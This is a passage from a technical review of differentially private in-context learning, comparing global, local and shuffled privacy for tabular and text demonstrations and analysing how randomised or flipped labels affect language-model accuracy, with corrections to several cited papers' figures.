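Either the experiments used bounds many times wider than the features' real ranges, or the code did not match the description, for example by mixing up units in the housing template. Either way, some of the prototypes behind the published accuracy figures were worse than the method requires. Clipping each average back to the feature's range, as Kulesza and colleagues do, would have corrected the out-of-range body mass index without weakening the privacy guarantee.

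### The guarantee after subsampling

Without the random sample in step 1, the prototypes would satisfy ε-differential privacy. The sample strengthens this to

ε′ = ln(1 + (n/N)(e^ε − 1)),

where N is the number of rows in the table and n the expected number in the sample. This is the subsampling formula from the first section, with the sampling rate q equal to n/N. The averaging argument given there limits how much one donor's row can raise the probability of an output. Differential privacy also limits how much the row can lower it.

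Let A be the probability that the output falls in some set when the donor is not in the sample, and B the same probability when the donor is. The overall probability is A if the table lacks the donor's row and (1 − q)A + qB if it includes the row. Since B is at least e^(−ε)A, A is at most 1/(1 − q + qe^(−ε)) times the probability with the row. That factor is at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1), because (1 − q + qe^(−ε))(1 − q + qe^ε) ≥ 1.

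For Adult at ε = 1, Carey and colleagues report 0.159, which matches the formula. For large budgets, the formula amounts to subtracting ln(N/n) from ε, which is 2.3 for a 10% sample. Two of their 40 reported values don't match the formula. For the housing table at ε = 5 they report 4.416, but 3,300 rows out of 16,512 give 3.416. For the bank table at ε = 50 they report 47.370, but the formula gives 47.697. Both look like typing errors, and neither affects the experiments.

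The proof requires each row to enter the sample independently, which is called Poisson sampling, and Carey and colleagues use it. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) show in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that the sampling method has to suit the definition of neighbouring datasets. Poisson sampling suits datasets that differ by adding or removing a record, but gives only a cumbersome bound for those that differ by replacing one. Drawing a fixed number of rows does not suit the add-or-remove definition, because a curator who must keep the table's size private cannot guarantee that it has that many rows.

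For this system, though, sampling makes the averages worse. A curator who wants ε′ = 0.159 on Adult can either sample 10% of the rows and use ε = 1, or keep every row and use ε = 0.159. With a single group, sampling adds noise of about 1.03 years to the average age, while keeping every row adds about 0.65 years. At ε = 5 (ε′ = 2.756), the sampled average is 5.5 times as noisy as the full-data average at the same ε′. Sampling adds more noise at every budget because it shrinks the group by a factor of q but reduces ε by a smaller factor (ε′ is never less than qε). It also adds its own random error and saves no noticeable time, since there are only 30,162 rows to sum.

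Carey and colleagues varied the sample from 1% to 75% of the rows on two tables. On Adult, sample size had little effect on accuracy above 2%. They kept the nominal ε at 5, so the actual ε rose from 0.9 to 4.7 as the sample grew, which weakened the privacy guarantee.

### Bounds and cut-points

Carey and colleagues set the noise scale for the sum using U − L as the sensitivity, a mistake that makes the noise too small for some features. Kulesza and colleagues point out that when a person joins or leaves, the sum changes by that person's whole value, whose magnitude can reach the larger of |L| and |U|. For ages from 0 to 120, both rules give 120. For the longitude of a Californian housing block, with bounds of −124 and −114 degrees, U − L is 10, but adding one block can change the sum by up to 124.

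With noise scaled to 10, the longitude sum uses 12.4 times its share of the privacy budget, and the latitude sum, with values from 32 to 42 degrees, uses 4.2 times its share. If the curator uses these bounds at ε = 1, the total ε for the nine attributes is about 1.8 before subsampling. Measuring longitude from the middle of the state, or choosing bounds that include zero, would restore the guarantee.

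The curator also has to set the bounds without using the data. Weekly hours can't exceed 168 and ages don't go much past 120, but capital gains have no natural ceiling. A bound of $99,999 produces the huge errors in the table above. A bound of $10,000 cuts the noise tenfold but counts a gain of $99,999 as $10,000, and large gains probably distinguish many of the high earners.

Carey and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that finding the bounds privately may use more privacy budget. *Private Means and the Curious Incident of the Free Lunch* (2024) also assumes the bounds are already known, though it calls choosing them a central issue in applied work. NIST notes that Google's differential privacy library and IBM's Diffprivlib both have tools that help analysts find bounds automatically. A curator who uses such a tool on the private table has to count the tool's ε in the total.

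The privacy budget does not cover the cut-points between groups here either. The blood-donor groups divide at 5 donations and at 10 months since the last one, and the diabetes groups at 4 pregnancies and 33 years of age. These are almost exactly the thresholds of the local version, which are the averages of the real tables.

### Groups that may be empty, and a label already known

Carey and colleagues assume that no group is empty. The privacy guarantee still holds with an empty group if the curator fixes the list of groups in advance and always releases k prototypes, though the empty group's prototype is then pure noise. The guarantee breaks if the curator drops a group because its true count is zero, since the number of prototypes would then reveal whether a lone member was in the sample. The curator can safely drop a group whose noisy count is small, because that decision uses only what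 the mechanism has already released.

The equal split also uses privacy budget to estimate values that the grouping already determines. Everyone in a group formed by label has the same label, but GDP-TabICL still computes a noisy histogram of the labels and picks the one with the highest count. In the group of 15 non-white women earning over $50,000, it picks the wrong label about 25% of the time at ε = 1. Sex and race are just as likely to be wrong, since the curator estimates them the same way. All three are correct only about 42% of the time, so a prototype built from these women could describe a white man on a low income.

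The curator could write the known values straight into the template. With k = 8 on Adult, the privacy budget would then cover 10 attributes instead of 13. GDP-TabICL also spends budget counting the same group again for each numeric feature, but the curator could get the group's size by adding up the cells of any noisy histogram. Together, these changes reduce the noise on the age sum from 3,120 to 1,200, and the error in the mean age of a group of 377 from about 8 years to about 3, with the same Laplace mechanism and the same total ε.

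### One prompt for every query

Answering more queries from the same prototypes uses no additional privacy budget, but choosing k does. A curator who builds prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 8 prototypes and compares them has made four releases from the same people's records. At ε = 1 each, the total is ε = 4 before the correction for sampling. Keeping the total at 1 would mean giving each release ε = 0.25, which requires four times the noise. Carey and colleagues also gave each of their five repeated trials a full budget, which is reasonable in an experiment on public tables but would multiply the privacy loss by five for real patients.

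## How much more noise does local protection need for the same budget?

A trusted curator adds noise once to a total, whereas under local privacy every person adds their own noise and the total accumulates all of it. At ε = 1, with the 30,162 census rows that Carey and colleagues used for demonstrations, an estimate of one yes-or-no share has about 118 times as much noise under local privacy. Demonstrations also have to show which features go with which labels, and local privacy increases the noise in those relationships by a far larger factor.

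### One yes-or-no share

Suppose a curator wants the share of people who earn more than $50,000. Adding, removing or replacing one person changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. Dividing by the number of people n, which the curator treats as public, gives

global noise = √2 / (εn).

A local collector starts from the share of "yes" reports, subtracts q and divides by p − q. One randomised report has a standard deviation of √(pq). Averaging n independent reports divides that by √n, and dividing by p − q magnifies what is left:

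local noise = √(pq) / ((p − q)√n) = e^(ε/2) / ((e^ε − 1)√n).

For small ε, the local error is close to 1/(ε√n), which is about √(n/2) times the global error. This ratio grows with the size of the dataset, even though both estimates improve.

Both kinds of noise add to sampling error. Even without privacy noise, a share near 50% computed from 30,162 people typically differs from the population share by about 0.29 percentage points. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for n = 30,162.

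| ε | Local noise | Global noise | Local, with sampling error | Global, with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.047 | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Demonstrations are meant to help a model with new people, so total error, including sampling error, matters more than the privacy noise alone. Global privacy adds almost nothing to the total error for a single share. Local privacy at ε = 1 roughly doubles it, which is equivalent to discarding all but about 6,400 of the 30,162 records. Reducing the local noise alone to the curator's 0.005 points would require data from about 420 million people.

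### Why a cleverer local method would not close the gap

Randomised response is a simple method from 1965, so one might expect a better one to exist. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, proved that for a single share there is little to gain. Their argument concerns how well anyone could tell two populations apart from the reports. If 50% of one population and 51% of another earn over $50,000, each true record supplies a small amount of evidence about which population it came from. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, summed over both directions. For any local method, the evidence in one report is at most

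min(4, e^(2ε)) × (e^ε − 1)² × (difference between the populations)².

At ε = 0.1 and a difference of 0.01, the information per report is at most 0.00000135, compared with 0.0004 for a true record. Any local method therefore needs at least about 300 times as many people as using the true records would. Randomised response supplies 0.00000100 per report, so the best possible local method could extract only about 35% more. In general, Duchi and colleagues find that local privacy cuts the effective sample size from n to about ε²n when ε is below 1, and to about ε²n/d for many problems with d attributes.

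At ε = 1 the constants in that bound are too loose to rule anything out. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, covered every budget, and allowed the collector to question people over any number of rounds. Apart from a constant factor, the effective sample size for d unrelated attributes is at most

n × min(ε, ε², d) / d.

For 13 attributes and 30,162 people, the effective sample size is about 2,300 at ε = 1 and 11,600 at ε = 5. The penalty disappears at ε = 13, where the effective sample size equals the full 30,162. The same limit holds for fitting a logistic regression, a simple classifier. Duchi and Rogers note that estimation can converge faster when attributes are correlated, as they usually are in real tables.

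LDP-TabICL does much worse than this limit because it splits the budget equally across attributes. At ε = 1 with 13 attributes, 30,162 randomised rows estimate any one share about as precisely as 45 true rows would. If the collector instead asked each person about one attribute, chosen at random, the whole budget could go to that answer. Each attribute would then get about 2,320 reports, which would be as precise as about 495 true ones. That is 11 times as many true rows, with the same ε and the same randomised response.

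The penalty grows even faster when the collector wants to find the most useful attribute. *Tight Lower Bounds for Locally Differentially Private Selection* (Ullman, 2018) studies how to pick the attribute with the highest average out of d. The number of records needed is proportional to log d for a trusted curator and to d log d for a local collector who questions everyone at once. Going from 32 attributes to 1,024 doubles the curator's requirement and multiplies the local collector's by 64.

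*Locally Private Gaussian Estimation* (Joseph, Mao and colleagues, 2018) found that local privacy also increases the error by a factor of roughly √n when estimating the average of values that follow a bell curve, so the problem does not come from reducing values to yes or no. In their method, half the people are used to estimate the average roughly. The other half then use randomised response to report whether their values are above or below that estimate. The same design would give LDP-TabICL a private way to set its thresholds, which Carey and colleagues took from the true averages.

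### The link between a feature and a label

Demonstrations depend on associations as well as shares. With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the association between a feature and the label is the average of their product. It is 1 if they always match, −1 if they never do, and 0 if matches and mismatches are equally common. When half the people have the feature, the association equals the rate of "yes" labels among those who have it minus the rate among those who don't. In the earlier invented example, 40% of recent donors gave again and 10% of the others did, so the association is 0.30.

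The standard error follows in two steps:

1. Randomising the feature and the label separately multiplies their average product by (p − q)², just as it does their covariance. The collector divides by (p − q)² to undo this.
2. Each reported product is +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over n people, the average has a standard error of about 1/√n, which the division then magnifies.

The result is

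standard error ≈ 1 / ((p − q)² √n).

With 13 yes-or-no attributes, each gets a budget of ε/13. At ε = 1, p − q is 0.0384 and its square is 0.00148. The square root of 30,162 is 173.7, so the standard error is 1/(0.00148 × 173.7) ≈ 3.9. The table gives the standard error for other budgets and for the blood-donor data, which has fewer attributes but also far fewer people.

| Total ε | p − q (13 attributes) | Standard error, 13 attributes, 30,162 people | Standard error, 5 attributes, 598 people |
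|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| No noise | 1 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

An association can't be larger than 1, so an estimate with a standard error of 3.9 contains almost no information. If the true association is 0.30, the estimate has the right sign about 53% of the time at ε = 1 and about 97% of the time at ε = 5. The collector must repair negative shares before drawing rows, which brings the estimate back into the possible range but can't recover the lost association. Carey and colleagues' view that reconstruction essentially negates the noise is therefore reasonable for pairs of attributes at ε = 10 and above, but wrong at ε = 1.

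Patterns that involve two features and the label are even harder to estimate, because the collector has to divide by (p − q)³. For the 13-attribute table at ε = 10, the standard error rises from 0.043 to 0.12. *The Power of Factorization Mechanisms in Local and Central Differential Privacy* (Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman, 2019) proves that a collector who wants every such pattern and questions everyone at once cannot avoid this kind of growth. Estimating all associations among up to w of d attributes to a fixed accuracy takes at least on the order of (d/w)^w people.

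A collector who needs only the link between each feature and the label can estimate it with much less noise by picking one of the 12 features at random for each person and asking whether it matches their label. The answer is a single yes or no, so it can use the whole privacy budget. About 2,500 people answer for each feature, and at ε = 1 the standard error is about 0.043, the same as LDP-TabICL's design has at ε = 10. However, the collector no longer gets whole rows and would have to construct demonstrations from the 12 separate links. Some people would also need to report a feature or label on its own, because a lopsided feature can match a lopsided label often without being related to it.

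A trusted curator who published the same 12 associations at a total of ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001, even if the guarantee covered replacing a record. That noise is less than a fifth of the sampling error.

### Local protection at scale

Local protection suits organisations with very large numbers of users. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google was using locally private methods to collect certain usage statistics from hundreds of millions of devices. It doesn't state the budget, so we can't tell from the paper how strong the protection was. Joseph and colleagues wrote that almost all industrial deployments of differential privacy were local, and listed Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla among the organisations using differential privacy.

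A large enough population can offset much of the noise. With 300 million people, LDP-TabICL's equal split over 13 attributes at ε = 1 would give a standard error of about 0.04 for an association, which is small enough to detect a strong one. A hospital or bank with 30,000 records has too little data to offset the noise this way.

### Is ε = 1 the same promise in both systems?

The same ε does not mean the same guarantee in Carey and colleagues' two systems, because the global label uses the add-or-remove definition and is quoted before subsampling. One can measure the net effect of these two differences by putting both systems on the replacement definition. Let s be the share of rows that the curator samples, and let A be the probability of some output when a given person is not in the sample. If the person is in the sample, their record can raise that probability to at most e^ε A, and a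 different record in its place can lower it to no less than e^(−ε) A. The ratio between the two tables is therefore at most

(1 − s + s e^ε) / (1 − s + s e^(−ε)),

and the logarithm of this ratio is the budget under replacement. With no sampling (s = 1) it is 2ε, the doubling described in the first section. With s = ½ it is exactly ε. Carey and colleagues sampled about half the rows of their four small tables, so the two differences cancel there, and the local and global labels mean the same thing. They sampled a tenth of the rows of Adult, where the labels mean different things.

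| ε as reported | Local, under replacement | Global on Adult, under replacement | Global on the four small tables, under replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | about 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.9 | about 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 | about 10 |

On Adult, the global system labelled ε = 1 gives a considerably stronger privacy guarantee than the local system with the same label. A global run labelled about 2.75 would match the local run at 1. Running the local system at the global system's ε of 0.22 would raise the standard error of an association from 3.9 to about 78.

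The ranking doesn't depend on the choice of definition. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) describes a version of local privacy that corresponds to adding or removing a person. It requires each report to look similar to a draw from one fixed distribution. Under that definition, randomised response over 13 attributes at ε = 1 has a budget of about 0.51, compared with 0.16 for the global system on Adult.

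These comparisons cover only what the curator releases, not the true records that the curator holds.

### Shuffling the reports

In the shuffle model, each person randomises their own record, encrypts the result so that only the collector can read it, and sends it to a shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' identities and passes the reports on in random order, which hides who sent which report. The shuffled reports as a whole satisfy ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and each report also keeps its weaker local guarantee.

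Mixing helps because other people's reports provide cover. Feldman and colleagues show that if each report satisfies local privacy at ε₀, then with probability at least e^(−ε₀) any other person's report behaves like a copy of what the target might have sent. They call these copies clones. With 30,162 people and ε₀ = 4.5, there are about 335 on average, split at random between the two values that the attacker wants to tell apart. The target adds one report to one side, while chance alone shifts the split by about 9. Their formula for the resulting budget is

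ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) × (8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)).

For n = 30,162 and δ = 0.000001, shuffling local reports made at ε₀ = 4.5 gives a guarantee of about ε = 1 under replacement. The noise in a single share falls from 0.55 to 0.06 percentage points, which is still 13 times the curator's noise but only about a fifth of the sampling error.

Cheu and colleagues explain the gain from shuffling for a single yes-or-no question. With shuffling, only ln(1/δ)/ε² people need to answer at random, up to a constant factor, however many take part. Under purely local privacy, a fixed fraction of everyone must do so. The error in a count of n people is proportional to 1/ε for a curator, √n/ε under local privacy, and √(ln(1/δ))/ε with shuffling, which does not grow with n.

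For demonstrations, the gain depends on what people report. The table compares the standard error of a feature–label association with 12 features, 30,162 people, and a guarantee of about ε = 1 under replacement.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Local, whole row with an equal split (as in LDP-TabICL) | 3.9 |
| Local, one feature–label question per person | 0.043 |
| Shuffled, whole row with an equal split | 0.20 |
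| Shuffled, one feature–label question per person | 0.020 |
| Trusted curator | 0.006 |

Shuffling makes LDP-TabICL's design about 20 times more accurate, but it is still too noisy to detect any but strong links. Each row must be sent as one message, because if its answers were shuffled separately, the collector could not tell which label belonged with which features. The 0.20 may be pessimistic, because *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that general bounds like this one use only ε₀ and ignore how the particular randomisation works.

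Later research has mostly settled how close shuffling can come to a curator for simple totals. *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) derives the smallest possible error for a yes-or-no count when each person sends one message. Randomised response is not always the best method. In the paper's worked example, its squared error is more than 1.5% higher than a rival method's, but for any fixed ε above zero this relative gap vanishes as δ approaches zero. Summing values between 0 and 1 is harder, because with one message each the smallest possible squared error grows as the cube root of n. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) avoids this growth with a method whose error comes arbitrarily close to that of the curator's Laplace noise, while people send barely more than one message each on average.

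Picking the strongest of many attributes still takes exponentially more people with a one-message shuffled method than with a curator. Cheu and colleagues prove that any such method with a shuffled guarantee of ε also satisfies local privacy at ε + ln n, so the local lower bounds apply to it in a weakened form.

All of this depends on the shuffler not colluding with the collector. Cheu and colleagues suggest a chain of servers, each of which reorders the messages and removes one layer of encryption, so that a single honest server is enough. Only honest participants count toward the guarantee, since people who collude with the collector provide no cover for others. If the shuffler fails, only the local guarantee remains. At ε₀ = 4.5, an attacker who starts at even odds between two possible records could become up to 98.9% sure, compared with 73% at ε = 1.

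## How does noise in the demonstrations change the model's predictions?

Noisy demonstrations reduce accuracy more when the model relies heavily on them. A language model that can already tell positive film reviews from negative ones loses little accuracy when some examples have the wrong label. Wrong labels do more harm when the task is to predict which donors will give again, because the model has only the examples to learn from.

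### What a demonstration supplies

A demonstration shows the model the answer format, the possible labels, the kind of input to expect, and which features go with which label. Randomising the labels damages only the last of these. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, separated the effects by testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no examples, with eight correct examples, and with eight examples whose labels were all swapped.

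| Task | No examples | Eight correct | Eight swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On the paired questions, examples with entirely wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points, so most of the gain must have come from the format and the wording. On the film reviews, true labels could add almost nothing to the model's accuracy, but false ones could lower it a lot. One swapped example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

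In Krishna Kumar's tests on film reviews, the model followed examples with swapped labels about half the time. This result is more informative than the "override rate" of exactly zero, from which Krishna Kumar concludes that models of up to 12 billion parameters can't adopt a reversed labelling. That rate is always zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters picked up flipped labels from examples.

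Random labels do less damage than swapped ones, because swapped labels form a consistent wrong rule and random ones largely cancel out. In a short prompt, though, random labels can all agree by chance. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, then asked about items from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, it was 42% with seven matching labels and 0% with eight. (These figures leave out items of the demonstrated class, which such a model gets right automatically.)

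If a prompt has one donor for each of two labels, and each donor randomises the label at ε = 1, the two reported labels match 39% of the time. With two donors per label, all four match 8% of the time, and with four per label, all eight match 0.3% of the time. Liu didn't test prompts that short and mostly used models without instruction training. In one instruction-tuned model, the usual chat formatting cut the loss to 18 points.

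### A flipped label in the gradient-descent picture

Zheng and colleagues' system, LDP-ICL, randomises only the labels. They explain the effect of a false label with their picture of in-context learning as a training step, specifically one step of gradient descent, which moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error on the examples. The real weights stay fixed, but the examples change the prediction as if the step had happened. For labels coded 0 and 1, the prediction becomes

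P(label 1) = σ( w·x + η × Σ (yᵢ − σ(w·xᵢ)) × (xᵢ·x) ).

In this formula, x is the question in numerical form, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the text and label of demonstration i. The score the model gives the question without demonstrations is w·x, and σ turns a score into a probability. The step size is η, and xᵢ·x measures how similar demonstration i is to the question.

Suppose a demonstration resembles the question and its true label is 1. Let c be the probability that the model predicts 1 without any demonstrations.

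- With the true label, the demonstration adds 1 − c to the score, times the step size and the similarity.
- With the label flipped, it adds −c, times the same two factors.

Flipping the label reverses the sign of the term and usually changes its size. If the model already gives the right label a probability of c = 0.9, a true label pushes towards the truth by 0.1 and a false one pushes away from it by 0.9. Randomised response reports the true label with probability p, so the average push towards the truth is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c. At ε = 1, p is 0.73. If the model gives both labels equal probability (c = 0.5), the average push is 0.23 towards the truth, a little under half of what true labels would give. If c = 0.9, the average push is 0.17 away from the truth.

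That push often does no harm, because the model's prior already favors the right answer. A model that is 95% sure of the right answer starts with a score of 2.9, and one that is 60% sure starts with 0.4. A total push of −1 makes the second model answer wrongly but not the first. Accuracy counts only final answers, so a strong prior can completely hide the effect of noise.

The formula predicts the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. Zheng and colleagues prove that a single attention head, the component that relates a question to earlier text, can be set up to compute this prediction, but they do not show that a commercial model works this way. Their claim that every true label raises the probability of the right answer does not always hold, because a truthfully labelled example from the other class lowers that probability if its text resembles the question.

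### What happened when GPT-3.5 got randomised labels

Zheng and colleagues tested LDP-ICL with GPT-3.5-turbo on four tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj), detecting hate speech (Ethos) and detecting text-message spam. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, and the figures are averages over six runs of 150 test items each.

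| | No examples | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | True labels | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped, on average | – | 50% | 38% | 27% | 12% | 4.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 77.1 | 75.6 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 37.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 57.3 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 18.8 |
| Hate speech | 83.0 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 76.7 |
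| Spam | 78.3 | 70.2 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 7.7 |

At ε = 3, where fewer than 5% of labels are false, accuracy is within 1.5 points of the unprotected level on every task. At ε = 1, where 27% of labels are false, accuracy falls by about 2 points on hate speech, 3 on film reviews, 10 on spam and 11 on subjective sentences. The drop on hate speech means little because the six runs on that task differed by several points.

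In the ε = 0 column, the demonstration labels are chosen at random with equal probability. On hate speech, these demonstrations still raised accuracy by 8 points over using no demonstrations, compared with 12 points with true labels. The 8-point gain must come from the comments themselves, the answer format and the two label names. On subjective sentences, random labels raised accuracy by 1 point, compared with 27 with true labels, so nearly all the benefit depended on the link between text and label. On spam, random labels lowered accuracy by 8 points.

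Accuracy also depends on the number of demonstrations. On film reviews with coin-toss labels, it fell from 81.0% with 16 demonstrations to 72.8% with 64. The formula predicts a drop because each additional coin-toss label moves a confident model's prediction closer to 50%. But accuracy with true labels also fell, from 95.8% to 92.6%, so false labels explain only part of the drop.

Zheng and colleagues report that when every label in the prompt was flipped, accuracy on film reviews fell from 55% with 4 demonstrations to 44% with 8, 33% with 16 and 32% with 64. They take this as evidence that the model learns the link between text and label from its examples and can override what it learned in pretraining. The general point is probably right, but the figures are not reliable. Their run-by-run results show accuracy rising from 35.8% with 16 demonstrations to 37.7% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.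 For subjective sentences with 32 demonstrations, they give 38% in one place and 18.8% in another. They also report 93% on that task with four flipped examples, which is higher than the model's accuracy with 32 correctly labelled ones.

### What label-only protection leaves out

Leaving the texts unprotected also weakens the protection of the labels, because the text often reveals the label. GPT-3.5-turbo with no examples correctly labelled 77% of the film reviews and 83% of the hate-speech items. Anyone who holds the text can match that accuracy, while the randomised label alone is right only 73% of the time at ε = 1. Protecting labels is more useful when the rest of the record reveals little about them. Zheng and colleagues mention votes in a presidential election, but their experiments use public texts whose labels a reader can mostly guess.

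Zheng and colleagues also used the true, unprotected labels to choose demonstrations, without counting this use toward the privacy budget. They tried several random seeds for each task, kept the demonstration set with the best validation accuracy, and used it at every value of ε. The test items came from the same validation data, so the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

The order of the demonstrations is a more serious leak. In all four prompts that Zheng and colleagues print, the true labels alternate strictly through 32 examples, starting with negative. If a service keeps that order after randomising the labels, anyone who knows the pattern can read each true label from its position, whatever the value of ε. Shuffling the demonstrations before randomising their labels would fix this. Picking 16 of each label would still require knowing the true labels, which a collector under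 local privacy doesn't.

Zheng and colleagues add that the privacy loss grows with the number of queries, but that is true only if the service randomises the same labels again for each query.

At ε = 3, LDP-ICL reached 94.1% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, compared with 95.8% for DP-ICL, which adds noise to the combined answers of several prompts, and 86.4% for PromptPATE, which uses private data to label public examples. The comparison is loose because the methods ran on different models and the LDP-ICL privacy budget covers only the label.

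LDP-ICL can also estimate what share of a dataset has each label. The model labels 1,000 film reviews or 500 comments using randomised demonstrations, and the estimate is the share of positive answers. At small ε, this estimate was closer to the true share than one made by applying Warner's coin flips to the labels of the same items. The model had an advantage because it used the text of each item, while Warner's method uses only the labels.

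### Newer language models and false labels

The best recent evidence comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026). Bodner studied hosted models that classify a text by assigning probabilities to a set of possible answers supplied with it. Each prompt contained up to 20 labelled examples, chosen from a pool for their similarity to the text. Bodner then replaced some of the labels in the pool with wrong ones.

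When 30% of the labels were wrong, a model called Jev lost 3.9 points if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other options and 7.0 points if they came from options close to the right one. In the second case, six other models lost between 4.4 and 29.0 points, with an average of 12.6, and four of them did clearly worse than with no examples. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, used as an ordinary chat model on one dataset, lost 11.7 points. When 10% of the labels were wrong, Jev lost 1.8 points and was still 8.1 points better than without examples.

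The losses were largest where the model was unsure beforehand, as expected from the gradient picture. Jev lost 15.5 points on items where its confidence without examples was between 50% and 80%, and 5.3 points where it was above 80%.

False labels also do more harm than missing ones. Bodner took prompts with three correct examples and either deleted some or gave them wrong labels. Deleting examples lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.8 points more when they all named the same wrong option than when they were spread over several. With only two labels, every false label names the same wrong option, so yes-or-no tasks like those in DP-TabICL always have the more harmful arrangement.

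At a given ε, randomised response produces fewer false labels with two possible labels than with many. A false-label rate of 30% corresponds to ε = 0.85 with two labels and to about ε = 5.9 with 150, because a false report can be any of the 149 other labels.

Cleaning the examples helps little. When Bodner corrected a random tenth of the noisy pool, accuracy recovered by 0.7 points, and a local collector couldn't make these corrections because it has no true labels. A collector could instead drop every example whose label differs from the model's prediction, which would use no privacy budget. Bodner tried this and accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 80.2% without it.

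Larger and newer language models don't seem to resist false examples better in general, and models that learn more from correct examples also tend to learn more from false ones. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that corrupting every label lowered GPT2-Large's score by 8.5 points and the larger GPT-J's by 17.9. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues gave models worked examples that all followed a pseudoscientific rule, with hints that the rule was somebody's personal theory. Among answers that followed either the facts or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the facts 55% of the time, and five other current models did so 14% to 45% of the time. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised the score on an ordinary test of in-context learning from 45% to 72%, while the share of factual answers fell from 28%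 to 24%.

Those false rules were consistent, unlike randomised labels, so they show how strongly models follow examples that agree with one another but not how models respond to conflicting examples.

### Prompts with many demonstrations

Label errors average out over enough examples. If 30% of labels are false and a model follows the majority label among similar examples, it is misled 30% of the time with one example, 16% with five, and less than 2% with 25. Tabular foundation models can take advantage of this because their contexts are much larger. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the model of that name, reports that with 30% of labels flipped, the model nearly matched the best possible classifier once it had at least 5,000 rows. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a newer version of TabICL, reports a test on six real datasets with up to half the labels replaced by random ones, which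 makes up to about a quarter of them false when there are two possible labels. TabICLv2 and a recent TabPFN version both lost less accuracy than methods based on decision trees, a standard choice for tables.

Whole-row local privacy is a much harder case. With 13 attributes at ε = 1, randomisation makes 48% of labels false. A majority vote would need about 2,700 reports from people just like the person being classified to reach the right answer with reasonable confidence. Randomisation also damages the features, so the model can't easily tell which people are alike. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN stayed accurate with mislabelled rows and with extra features that were irrelevant or overlapped with others, but those tests used synthetic data and left the useful features intact.

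There is less evidence for long prompts to language models. *MAPLE* (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 prompts of 120 demonstrations, some with true labels and the rest with labels that a model had guessed. More true labels generally helped, though well-chosen guessed labels could make up for missing true ones. This result may not carry over to randomised response, which falsifies labels equally often on easy and difficult cases, whereas a model guesses wrong mostly on difficult ones.

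Studies of small transformers disagree. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports models that fitted the false labels in their context but still classified new cases correctly when 40% of the context labels were flipped. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) found that noise in 10 of 39 examples clearly hurt predictions. But the 2025 models had to predict numbers, and the noise shifted those numbers instead of flipping labels.

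The position of the errors may also matter. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found that later correct examples can suppress early errors, while errors near the end of the prompt do more damage. The 2025 study of number prediction found no effect of position. Even if position matters, a collector can't make use of it, because a randomised report doesn't show whether it is false.

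### Rows that contradict themselves and prototypes that blur

LDP-TabICL randomises features as well as labels, so the answers in a reported row can conflict. In the true rows of the blood-donor table, the answers about the number of donations and the total volume always agree, because every donation is the same size. At a total of ε = 5, they disagree in 39% of the randomised rows.

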